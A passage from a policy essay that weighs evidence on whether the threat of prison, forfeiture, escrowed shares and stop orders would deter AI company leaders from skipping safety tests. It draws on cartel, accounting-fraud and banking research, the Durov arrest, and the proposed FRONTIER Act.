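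Musk did not attend an interview scheduled for 20 April. In May the prosecutor's office asked investigating judges to place him, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage at which French judges examine the evidence before deciding whether to order a trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August a senior Paris prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

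The US Justice Department refused to help the French investigators, according to the Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry*. As long as Musk stays out of France and the American government protects him, a French conviction might restrict where he can travel without putting him in prison.

Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in August after the Hugging Face break-in, but reports do not describe it as criminal. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions computer-crime laws among those the attorneys general might use.

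### Tracing a harm to one decision

The Florida case also shows how hard it can be to connect a harm to a particular leader. A model's answer may depend on its training data, later safety training, filters and the user's wording. Different people control these. Another company may also have modified the model or given it access to other systems. Axios notes that responsibility can be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that deployed it and the user.

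Courts do not always need to understand the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying the car's data. But Lior was discussing civil cases, in which a claimant usually has to show only that fault is more likely than not. If a leader skipped a test that would have caught a dangerous flaw 60% of the time, a civil court might award damages, but there would clearly be room for reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

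Problems of proof like this weaken a result offence further. Suppose again that the shortcut has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and that prosecutors are certain to discover any such harm. Public anger doubles the chance of a charge to 40%, but the chance of proving the mental state falls to 40%. If the other steps are unchanged, the chance of prison is about 0.13%, a twenty-fifth of the chance when skipping the tests is itself a crime.

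### A catastrophe that leaves no court

A result offence also cannot deter leaders with the threat of punishment for a disaster that would kill them or destroy the legal system. Suppose that skipping two tests creates a 1.9% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion. The expected death toll is 19 from the accident and 8 million from the catastrophe, but the leader can go to prison only after the accident. A test that removed only the risk of catastrophe would prevent almost all of the expected deaths without reducing the leader's chance of prison.

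A partial collapse could have a similar effect, because prosecutors might lose the company's records, or an emergency government might need the leader's help to regain control of the AI.

If skipping the test is itself a crime, prosecutors can act while the courts still work. They might have to move much faster than they did against Blankenship, who was convicted more than five and a half years after the explosion.

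## Has the threat of prison changed how executives behave?

Researchers have studied managers who fixed prices, falsified accounts or ran dangerous workplaces, and bankers who stood to lose their own savings. Few had close to a billion dollars at stake, and most were employees rather than founders. Their behaviour is still the best available test of calculations about what deters executives.

### Reviews of research on corporate crime

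The widest search for evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues looked for every quantitative study of whether laws, inspections and punishments reduce corporate crime, and found 265 that qualified. Some studies used official records of offences, and others asked people whether they would break the law in an imagined situation.

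Eleven of the studies measured the correlation between punishment and individual offending at a single point in time. The average was 0.029, where zero means no relationship and one means that punishment predicts behaviour perfectly. If half of all managers broke the law, this would mean that about 48.5% of those facing harsher punishment did so, against 51.5% of the rest. The uncertainty range was −0.08 to 0.14. At the top of that range, the gap would be substantial, at 43% against 57%. At the bottom, harsher punishment would go with slightly more crime.

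Simpson and her colleagues calculated 25 such averages for different measures and types of offender. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance even if nothing worked. All four were for either regulatory policy, such as inspections, or several kinds of measure used together. Punishment alone had no significant effect on individuals or companies.

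This is weak evidence that punishment fails. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies, and few of those studies could separate the effect of punishment from other differences between companies. The review also counts both prison and fines as punitive sanctions, so it can't isolate the effect of the threat of prison. But better data might not help the case for deterrence, because Simpson and colleagues found that older and less rigorous studies tended to report stronger effects.

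A later analysis by some of the same researchers reached a similar result. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) described plans for another update, which does not appear to have reported results.

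Averages can also hide differences between people. In 1996 Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives descriptions of corporate crimes and asked how likely they would be to commit them. The threat of punishment made little difference to people who thought the act was seriously wrong, since they wouldn't have done it anyway. It had more effect on those with weaker moral objections. An AI leader who sees skipping a test as a technicality might therefore respond to the threat more than one who thinks it is seriously wrong. However, answers to a questionnaire may not predict how people would act with a billion dollars at stake.

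### Price-fixing cartels

The most direct evidence about prison comes from cartels, groups of competing companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. The United States has allowed prison sentences for this since 1890, but *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2012) reports that nobody served a day for it in the first 70 years. Congress made price-fixing a felony in 1974 and raised the maximum sentence to ten years in 2004. Until 1999, prosecutors usually let foreign executives avoid prison if they pleaded guilty and cooperated, but after that foreign executives began going to prison too.

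Werden, Hammond and Barnett, who all worked for the US Justice Department's antitrust division, report in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that members of international cartels told the division about conspiracies that covered the rest of the world but "stopped at the U.S. border because the participants feared going to jail". If their account is accurate, this is a very close comparison, because the same executives sold the same product at the same time and broke the law only where they thought they would not be locked up.

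The enforcers don't name these cartels or say how many there were. The witnesses also had reason to please the prosecutors they were talking to. Cartels had reasons besides prison to fear the United States, where victims can sue for three times their losses. In an earlier presentation, *Ten Strategies For Winning The Fight Against Hardcore Cartels* (Hammond, 2005), Hammond said that cartels had avoided the American market because they feared "U.S. detection and sanctions", which could include fines and lawsuits as well as prison. The OECD's *Criminalisation of cartels and bid rigging conspiracies* (2020) describes the evidence on prison and cartels as anecdotal and finds no systematic proof of deterrence.

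The Justice Department officials also searched their records for repeat offenders. They found no company or individual that had been convicted in the United States after 23 July 1999 and then joined another cartel that the department prosecuted. They credit "meaningful prison terms" for this. Between 23 July 1999 and October 2011, American courts sent 149 people to prison for cartel activity, 58 of them for a year or more.

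The economist John Connor counted repeat offending more broadly, including any company that took part in more than one cartel, even if it had joined them all before its first conviction. By a similar measure, the OECD reports that 14% of the parent companies in its database of international cartels were involved in more than one between 1989 and 2018. The officials' definition is better for judging whether a punishment changed later behaviour, but officials can count only the cartels they discover. Suppose each of 100 convicted companies has a 10% chance of joining a new cartel and, if it does, a 15% chance of being caught. The chance of finding no repeat offenders would still be 22%.

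A convicted executive may also be unable to offend again after losing the job that made price-fixing possible. The absence of repeat offenders provides little evidence about whether the threat of prison restrains leaders who have never been convicted, which is what matters for AI.

### Why prison might work better on a cartel than on an AI company

An executive who fixes prices for an employer may expect the employer to pay any fine, but the employer cannot go to prison in the executive's place. One senior executive told a former head of the antitrust division that, once his liberty was at risk, "there is nothing that the company can do for me". The same would be true for the founder of an AI company, so this part of the argument applies to founders too.

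Evidence from other executives is hard to apply to AI leaders, who stand to gain far more. Robert Lande and Joshua Davis, two law professors, valued a year in prison at $2 million when they compared criminal penalties with private lawsuits, and thought even that was too high. Werden and colleagues reply that some defendants have spent more than $2 million on lawyers to avoid prison and would pay much more to be certain of avoiding it. At $2 million a year, even a certain 20-year sentence would amount to only $40 million, against a gain of $1 billion. The executives who paid those legal fees probably valued their freedom at far more than they spent, but nobody has observed how much more.

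Cartels are also easier to disrupt than a decision made inside one company. A cartel may collapse if a single important member refuses to take part, so the threat of prison needs to deter only one of several executives. The threat also gives members a reason to betray each other. Under the antitrust division's leniency programme, the first company to confess escapes prosecution, as do employees who cooperate. Since 1999, cases helped by such confessions have accounted for more than 90% of the sales affected by the cartels the division prosecuted.

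The record of American cartel enforcement reflects the combined effect of prison and an unusually good way of finding offenders. A new AI crime might carry prison without an equally good detection method, because the leader of an AI company who skips a safety test has no rival conspirator who could confess. Some employees will know, and one of them could refuse to help or report the violation, but they usually work for the person they would be accusing.

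### When executives ignore the threat

Britain made price-fixing a crime in 2002, with a maximum sentence of five years. One manager who later went to prison had read about the change in the newspapers and told colleagues they would have to think about whether to continue, but nobody proposed stopping. *Should Cartels be Criminalised in New Zealand?* (Moore, 2012), a student dissertation, quotes his explanation from a 2011 interview: "I just didn't give it a thought." He said he would have agreed at once if someone had suggested stopping.

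This man never weighed the chance of prison against what he stood to gain. A longer maximum sentence would probably have made no difference, but an objection from one colleague might have stopped him.

Many executives don't know the law well enough to weigh the risk of prison against the gains from breaking it. After Australia made cartels a crime in 2009, University of Melbourne researchers surveyed businesspeople. According to the OECD's summary, too few of them knew about the law and its penalties, or thought detection and prosecution likely, to support the official case for deterrence. The leaders of frontier AI companies have large legal departments and would certainly hear about a law that could imprison them. It is harder to say whether they would think about it on the day a rival announced a new model.

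Statistical studies of cartels have not settled whether prison deters price-fixing, partly because so few countries use it. Irish courts, for example, suspended every prison sentence they gave to price-fixers up to the early 2020s. *An Empirical Inquiry into Cartel Overcharges and Cartel Fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) studies fines instead. It uses a database of 1,304 cartels from 1990 to 2017 to compare trends in overcharges, the extra amounts that cartels make customers pay, before and after the European Commission issued new rules on fines in 2006. The new rules seem to have reduced overcharges in the European Union.

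The European Commission can fine companies but cannot imprison anyone, so this result suggests that fines alone have some effect. An earlier study by Yuliya Bolotova found that overcharges were generally lower in American and European markets than in Asian ones. If prison were the main restraint, overcharges should be noticeably lower in the United States than in Europe. But overcharges are rough estimates from many sources, and they exist only for known cartels. They also measure how much a cartel raised prices, not how many executives decided against joining one.

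### Signing the accounts under threat of prison

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made the threat of prison much more direct for the heads of large companies. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of every public company to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20, the same maximum as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. An AI law could easily copy this design by making a leader certify that the company has run the required tests.

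In a 2010 study, Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter compared risk-taking by American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with risk-taking by British and Canadian companies, which the law mostly did not cover. The American companies cut their investment and research spending relative to the others, held more cash, and had less volatile share prices. This is some of the best evidence that a law threatening executives personally can make large companies more cautious.

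It is much weaker evidence about prison in particular. The same Act changed the rules for boards, auditors and internal controls, and any of these changes could have discouraged risky projects. American technology companies were also recovering from the dot-com collapse, which may have affected them differently from their foreign counterparts. The caution that followed also may not be the right kind. A drug company that cancels a research project reduces its financial risk without making its existing drugs safer. An AI company might respond to a similar law by cutting research into safer methods because nobody could certify the results.

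Executives may also have changed how they misled investors. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed how they ran the business to raise reported profit, for example by cutting useful spending just before the end of a quarter. This is usually legal. Similarly, an AI leader afraid to sign a false test report might instead choose tests that the model was sure to pass.

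Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Signing a report makes it harder for a leader to deny involvement in it, but prosecutors still have to prove that the leader knew it was false.

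### What happens to managers who misreport

Executives caught falsifying accounts suffer heavily. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom US regulators and prosecutors identified as responsible for financial misrepresentation in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them openly fired. They also lost money through fines, bans on future employment and the fall in their company's shares. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

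Even if all of that 28% had gone to jail, the average for everyone identified would have been about 1.2 years. For the leader with $20 billion, under logarithmic utility and counting only lost spending, an average of about ten weeks in prison would outweigh a gain of $1 billion, and about a year and a half would outweigh $10 billion. If the authorities discovered half of all violations and then treated AI leaders like these managers, the average for all violators would be about seven months, enough to outweigh a gain of $1 billion or $2 billion but not $10 billion. Seven months is about six times the 35 days in the illustrative chain of prosecution, mainly because that chain assumed that prosecutors would charge only a fifth of the guilty leaders they discovered.

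Managers kept falsifying accounts throughout these 28 years, so the penalties did not deter everyone. Those managers may not have expected to be caught. In a 2013 survey by Ilia Dichev and colleagues, 60% of finance chiefs said companies misreport because they believe nobody will find out. Karpoff and his colleagues have no data on managers who considered fraud and decided against it, or on those who got away with it. Their cases also end before white-collar prosecutions fell to their recent low.

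A board would also find it much harder to dismiss a founder with voting control, such as Musk or Zuckerberg, than a hired chief executive. Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to be forced out when their company was well governed, and that losing the job was by far the most likely punishment. If a founder can avoid dismissal, deterrence depends more on the threat of prison.

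### Unsafe workplaces and failed banks

Australia's laws on workplace deaths seem close to what a law for AI executives would look like, since they punish executives for careless decisions that harm other people. But there seems to be no convincing study of whether they have saved lives, partly because the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. In a state with 60 workplace deaths a year, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about eight. If a new law prevented a tenth of the deaths, it would take years to tell whether the fall of six was due to the law. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rarer still, so researchers might never be able to measure a law's effect by counting them.

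Less serious injuries are common enough to study. In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than anything on executives and prison, and the result agrees with the Campbell review's more favourable results for regulatory policy. The penalties after inspections were mostly modest fines on the employer.

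Britain tried to make senior bankers personally accountable after the financial crisis. Its Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to record which executive is responsible for which part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their part. Under a separate criminal offence, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

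In a 2020 survey by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of firms said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms had an obvious reason to give their own regulator a favourable answer, and the survey did not measure whether they took fewer dangerous risks. Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to the threat of prison, because nobody appears to have been prosecuted for causing a bank to fail. Like every result offence, the crime applies only after the harm has happened, in this case the failure of a bank. The best-known penalty under the regime is a fine of £642,430, which regulators imposed in 2018 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job for another three years.

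Personal liability can also change who is willing to lead. K. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found in 2021 that some independent directors in India left their boards because a reform had made them personally liable for corporate misconduct. If the most cautious people resign from AI companies first, a harsh law could leave bolder ones in charge. This is probably a smaller danger with founders, who would have to abandon companies they have spent years building.

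### Bankers who could lose their own money

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) is the cleanest study of personal exposure, though it involves no crime. It examines bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a wife's property generally came under her husband's control when they married, and his creditors could take it. Reforms protected the property of women who married after a certain date. As a result, two bankers in the same state could face different losses from the same bad loan if one had married a few years later than the other.

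Suppose each banker had $10,000 of his own and his wife brought another $10,000 to the marriage. If his bank collapsed and its creditors pursued him for everything, the banker who married under the old law could lose $20,000, while the other could lose only $10,000. Both would gain the same amount from a successful gamble.

The protected bankers ran riskier banks, which borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and were more likely to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest among men who had married into wealthy families, as one would expect if protecting the money caused the difference. Couples chose when to marry, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but few bankers are likely to have timed their weddings to suit their lending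 policy.

Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs found similar evidence when they compared about 4,200 American banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. In some of these states, shareholders of a failed bank had to pay in extra money. In others, they had ordinary limited liability and lost only their investment. Banks whose shareholders had limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble.

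Like AI founders, these bankers controlled the risks their companies took, owned part of the business, and could leave other people with the losses. But the bankers in these studies risked only their money and property. Prison is a harsher penalty, since a banker who lost the family home kept his freedom and could look for other work. Prison is also less certain. Creditors came for a banker's property almost automatically when his bank failed, whereas a leader goes to prison only after a long and uncertain prosecution. The New England evidence therefore supports the idea that people take more care when they expect to suffer from a failure themselves, but it does not show that a small chance of prison has the same effect.

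The bankers also had far less money at stake. They stood to lose most of what made them comfortable, while a founder with a few hundred million dollars outside the company would still be very rich after losing their entire stake in it.

### Pavel Durov and Telegram

Pavel Durov is one of the few billionaires whose company published comparable figures from before and after his arrest. He founded and owns Telegram, a messaging service with close to a billion users. Forbes estimated his fortune at about $15.5 billion in 2024. For years Telegram claimed on its website that it had disclosed "0 bytes" of user data to third parties, including governments. Its privacy policy allowed it to give the authorities a user's phone number and IP address only if a court confirmed that the user was a terrorism suspect.

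French police arrested Durov when he landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation for several suspected offences, including refusing to give information to the authorities and complicity in running a platform that let organised gangs carry out illegal transactions. The complicity offence carries up to ten years in prison. He had to post €5 million in bail, report to the police twice a week and stay in France. He denied wrongdoing and called it misguided to charge a chief executive with crimes that other people commit on a platform.

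On 23 September, less than a month after his release, Durov announced that if the authorities made a valid legal request, Telegram would give them the phone numbers and IP addresses of people who broke its rules. In December, after refusing for years, Telegram joined a British scheme for detecting images of child abuse.

Telegram fulfilled far more requests for user data as 2024 went on, according to its transparency reports. It fulfilled four French requests in the first quarter, six in the second, 210 in the third, when the police arrested Durov, and 673 in the fourth. In the United States, it fulfilled 14 requests in the first nine months of the year, affecting 108 users. By the end of December, the U.S. total had reached 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users.

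Durov instead attributed the rise in Europe to more European authorities sending their requests to the contact point that Telegram had set up under the European Union's Digital Services Act. He also said that little had changed, because Telegram had been able to disclose criminals' data in most countries since 2018. It had indeed fulfilled between about 2,100 and 2,500 requests from India in each of the first three quarters of 2024. The reports count only the requests that Telegram fulfilled, so they can't show whether it became more willing to help or the police simply asked more often. News of the arrest and the new policy must have encouraged many police forces to send requests.

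The European law can't explain the American figures, though, because it doesn't apply to American police. Almost all of the American increase came after the September announcement. Advertisers, investors and the app stores it depends on also gave Telegram reasons to clean up its reputation, but those reasons existed before August. The timing makes it likely that the arrest caused at least part of the change.

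The threat had much less effect on Durov before police arrested him. French prosecutors had begun investigating Telegram months earlier, and he flew to Paris anyway. He later described the accusation that he was personally responsible as surprising. Four days in custody and the prospect of being stuck in France seem to have influenced him more than the maximum sentence set by law. Judges lifted his last travel restrictions in November 2025, and by then no court had tried him.

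Telegram could also hand over the data of a few thousand users without losing its business, whereas an AI leader who obeys a strict law might lose a race worth billions. Durov's case is good evidence that arrest can change the conduct of a billionaire who controls his company, when the authorities want something he can give up without losing much. But the case involved only one man, and he could end his refusal to cooperate at any time. A leader who has already released a dangerous model may be unable to undo the release.

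### How much this supports for a founder with billions at stake

I think the evidence supports a real but modest effect of the threat of prison on salaried executives, which depends on whether they expect to be caught. The cartel witnesses are believable, and so is the caution that followed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, but in both cases the threat of prison came with other changes. None of the studies provides an estimate that could be used in Becker's condition, such as how much less often executives offend when their chance of prison rises from 3% to 10%.

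There is little evidence about founders. They have more to lose from prison than middle managers and more power to avoid dismissal, and no study compares the two groups under the same criminal law. The most relevant study would compare founders who hold large stakes with founders who have sold most of their shares, all facing the same threat of prison, but there may never be enough of them for a statistical test.

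Most of the offences in this research also paid off slowly. A cartel collects its extra profits over years, and falsifying accounts requires new lies every quarter, so a frightened executive has many chances to stop. An unsafe release could be a single decision made within a week, with most of the gain arriving before any investigator does. The managers in these studies also did not believe that breaking the law would save millions of lives or keep a dangerous rival from winning, so the research on executives provides no evidence about leaders who do.

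## What would make the threat stronger, or replace it?

An unsafe release could pay off within weeks, while a trial takes years. A legislature that wants to satisfy Becker's condition, p × d(s) > g, can lengthen the sentence, take back the gain, make punishment more likely, or stop the project before the leader gains anything.

### Taking back the gain

In forfeiture, the state takes property or gains connected with a crime. In the earlier example, a leader with $20 billion kept the extra $10 billion from the shortcut even after a conviction. Under linear utility, deterring that leader required a 67% chance of a 20-year sentence.

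If the court takes the $10 billion, a convicted leader still has $20 billion but spends half of the next 40 years in a cell, and so gets only $10 billion of benefit from it. A leader who escapes punishment has $30 billion, and a careful one has $20 billion. In billions of dollars, the shortcut breaks even when:

(1 − p) × 30 + p × 10 = 20

The break-even probability is therefore 50%. If the court takes the whole fortune, the 10 in the formula becomes almost zero and the break-even probability falls to 33%.

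The table also uses logarithmic utility and the three-year term from the illustrative prosecution. A leader who forfeits everything has $20,000 a year left to live on.

| What the leader loses besides liberty | Linear, 20 years | Linear, 3 years | Logarithmic, 20 years | Logarithmic, 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 444% | 7.7% | 51% |
| The $10 billion gain | 50% | 87% | 7.4% | 35% |
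| The whole $30 billion | 33% | 33% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Forfeiture makes the most difference when the sentence is short. A judge can also order it after a conviction that leads only to probation. In the illustrative chain, the leader had a 7.2% chance of a lasting conviction but only a 3.2% chance of prison. A 7.2% chance of losing everything would deter the leader with logarithmic utility from the $10 billion shortcut, but a 3.2% chance of three years in prison is far too weak a threat to do so.

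Prison alone may do little to deter leaders who want money for a cause, but a 33% chance of losing their whole fortune would deter them even without a prison sentence. Losing only the gain from the crime would not deter them unless conviction were certain, because at worst they would end up where they started.

American law makes it very hard to take the whole fortune. Federal courts can order people to forfeit the proceeds of certain crimes, and can often take other property of equal value if the proceeds have been hidden or spent. But AI founders acquired most of their shares lawfully, years before any shortcut. In 1790 the first Congress banned the forfeiture of a convict's whole estate, and the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in undeclared cash. The money was lawfully his, and the Supreme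 Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence.

A founder who had endangered thousands of people would have a weaker case against forfeiture than Bajakajian had, but a court might still refuse to take $20 billion for skipping a test. Taking a leader's whole fortune could also backfire, because after skipping one test, the leader would have no more money to lose by skipping the rest. If the court took only the gain, prosecutors would have to show how much of the rise in the share price came from skipping the test.

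Federal judges can already fine a convicted person up to twice the gain from an offence. Under linear utility, adding a $20 billion fine to a 20-year sentence would lower the break-even probability to 40%, but the ban on excessive fines applies here too. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that the state should rely on fines as far as it can and use prison where they fall short, and few offenders have more wealth to fine than the founder of a frontier AI company.

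### Pay and shares that a leader can lose without a trial

A clawback makes executives return pay they have already received. Since 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have had to recover incentive pay from executives when corrected accounts show that it was too high, even if nobody did anything wrong. A safety law could require the same when a company skips a test, but it would have little effect on founders. Dario Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock, which is less than a thousandth of his $20 billion stake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). A clawback would hurt a salaried laboratory head much more.

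The shares that founders already own are a better target. A bank could hold them in escrow for several years after each major release and return them only if no serious violation came to light. In the earlier gamble, a $20 billion stake had a 60% chance of becoming $35 billion and a 40% chance of becoming worthless. If the leader can sell half the shares at the higher price before investors learn that the model is dangerous, failure still leaves $17.5 billion, and the gamble is worth $28 billion on average. With all the shares in escrow, the average falls to $21 billion, which cuts the expected gain from $8 billion to $1 billion.

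The last $1 billion remains because shares can't fall below zero. A cash deposit could remove it. The leader would sell $2.5 billion of shares before the release and deposit the money with a regulator, who would keep it if there were a disaster. The gamble would then be worth $19.9 billion on average, slightly less than the $20 billion from being careful.

*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) recommends paying managers partly in debt-like claims, such as pensions. These claims pay a fixed sum while the company is solvent and a share of whatever is left if it goes bankrupt. If the leader held $5 billion of such claims and $15 billion of shares, the gamble would be worth about $19.3 billion on average. That is less than the $20 billion the leader already holds, so the leader would do better to be careful.

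Debt-like pay also gives a leader a reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose the company has $100 billion of assets and the leader's $5 billion claim ranks equally with the victims' claims. The leader would recover about $3.2 billion after an accident that does $150 billion of damage, but only $0.5 billion after one that does $1 trillion. The shares are worthless in both cases, so a leader who owned only shares would have no financial reason to prefer the smaller accident. A bonus that disappears in any bankruptcy has the same weakness, which is why Edmans and Liu prefer debt to such bonuses. But they usually recommend more shares than debt, because shares do more to encourage effort.

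The insurer AIG announced a version of this after its government rescue, linking incentive pay to the value of its bonds, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Writing in City AM, Edmans explains that a board elected by shareholders might agree to such pay because lenders charge more interest when they expect a chief executive to gamble. That reason is weaker for an AI company, because most of its potential victims aren't its lenders. Gete and Gomez (2018) examine a similar problem, in which banks' forced sales of assets hurt outsiders. In their model, banks borrow more than is good for society when neither shareholders nor executives take that harm into account. This suggests that a regulator, rather than the board, might have to require debt-like pay.

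Some features of debt-like pay could weaken the incentive to be careful. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* points out that some executive pensions are partly secured, and that executives may be able to invest deferred pay in shares or withdraw it early. Alces, a critic of debt-like pay, considers it an inefficient way to adjust incentives as a company changes.

No frontier AI company appears to have said publicly that its leaders would lose pay or shares after a safety failure. The closest precedent may be Microsoft, which has tied part of its senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity since 2024. Conditions based on commercial results are easier to find. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

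Lawmakers could also make shortcuts less profitable for the company. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, developers that publish an AI model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run it) would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if they had taken care. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that liability can supplement regulation but not replace it, partly because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

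### Making a short sentence likely

A 3% chance of 20 years in prison and a 30% chance of two years both come to an expected 0.6 years. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, the short, likely sentence is about twice as strong a threat. If the first year brings 200 units of disutility and each later year brings 10, the short sentence is more than five times as strong a threat. Forfeiture widens the difference, because the leader would also be ten times as likely to lose the gain. Only someone who finds each year in prison worse than the last would fear the long sentence more.

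The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill introduced in July by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, contains a narrow conduct offence. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would name the company and the model and describe the restrictions, so a leader who received it and carried on could hardly claim ignorance.

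The bill treats a skipped assessment much more lightly. The company would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, three months of penalties would cost a leader who owns a tenth of the company about $9 million. The same maximum applies to knowingly false statements in a public safety report. A general federal law already makes lying to a government agency a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress could make punishment more certain by also making it a crime to knowingly skip a required assessment, with a sentence of a year or two.

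Such a charge would be easier to prove if, before each release, the chief executive had to sign a statement that the company had run the required tests and reported the results accurately, much as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires for accounts. Leaders who would otherwise only set a deadline would have to ask how their staff met it. The FRONTIER Act requires a signature from the lead outside assessor, but not from the developer's chief executive.

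Rewards could encourage employees to report violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An AI engineer with $20 million of company shares might need more. If a report cut the share price by a fifth, the engineer would lose $4 million and perhaps a career. A 30% share of a $1 million penalty is only $300,000, but 1% of a forfeited $1 billion gain is $10 million. Polinsky and Shavell warn that when anyone can claim a reward, too many people may waste effort hunting for violators. That is less of a problem with skipped tests, because few people outside the company would know about them.

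Placing outside evaluators inside the companies would raise the chance of discovery more directly. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors and give them access to records, systems and staff. The assessors would report to the government at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. California lawmakers also want independent auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't.

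Under the bill, each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, which could make the assessor reluctant to report problems, but the government could revoke the licence of an assessor that missed serious ones. The trade group NetChoice objected to similar audits in another federal bill because they could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

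Together, these measures could raise the chance of prison in the illustrative chain from 3.2% to about 31%. This assumes that evaluators raise the chance of discovery to 95%, and that a clear offence and a signed certificate raise the chance of a charge to 60% and the chance of proving the mental state to 90%. It also assumes that judges are more willing to impose a short prison sentence, and do so 75% of the time. These figures are guesses, but the biggest improvement comes from charging more of the guilty leaders whom the authorities discover.

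### Stopping the project or removing the leader

Officials may be able to stop a leader who doesn't fear prison. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. If someone was about to violate an order, the Attorney General could ask a court to forbid the violation without proving that it would cause irreparable harm.

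Stop orders also make prison a stronger deterrent by reducing a leader's expected gain. If officials stopped 70% of unsafe releases before launch, a $1 billion shortcut would be worth $300 million on average. For the leader with logarithmic utility, the break-even chance of a three-year sentence would fall from 6.4% to about 1.9%, which is below the 3.2% in the original chain.

The FRONTIER Act has only been referred to a committee, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would enforce emergency shutdown orders with civil penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Lieu's office. An Anthropic founder who owns 1.4% of the company would bear about $280,000 of the maximum daily penalty. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,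 argues that the draft could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. Anthropic has promised changes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Regulators can also remove a leader from office, often much sooner than prosecutors can secure a prison sentence. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled an SEC fraud case in March 2018. She gave up voting control, returned 18.9 million shares, paid $500,000 and accepted a 10-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. She entered prison more than five years later, in May 2023. Elon Musk kept much more power when he settled an SEC case later in 2018 over statements about taking Tesla private. He paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive.

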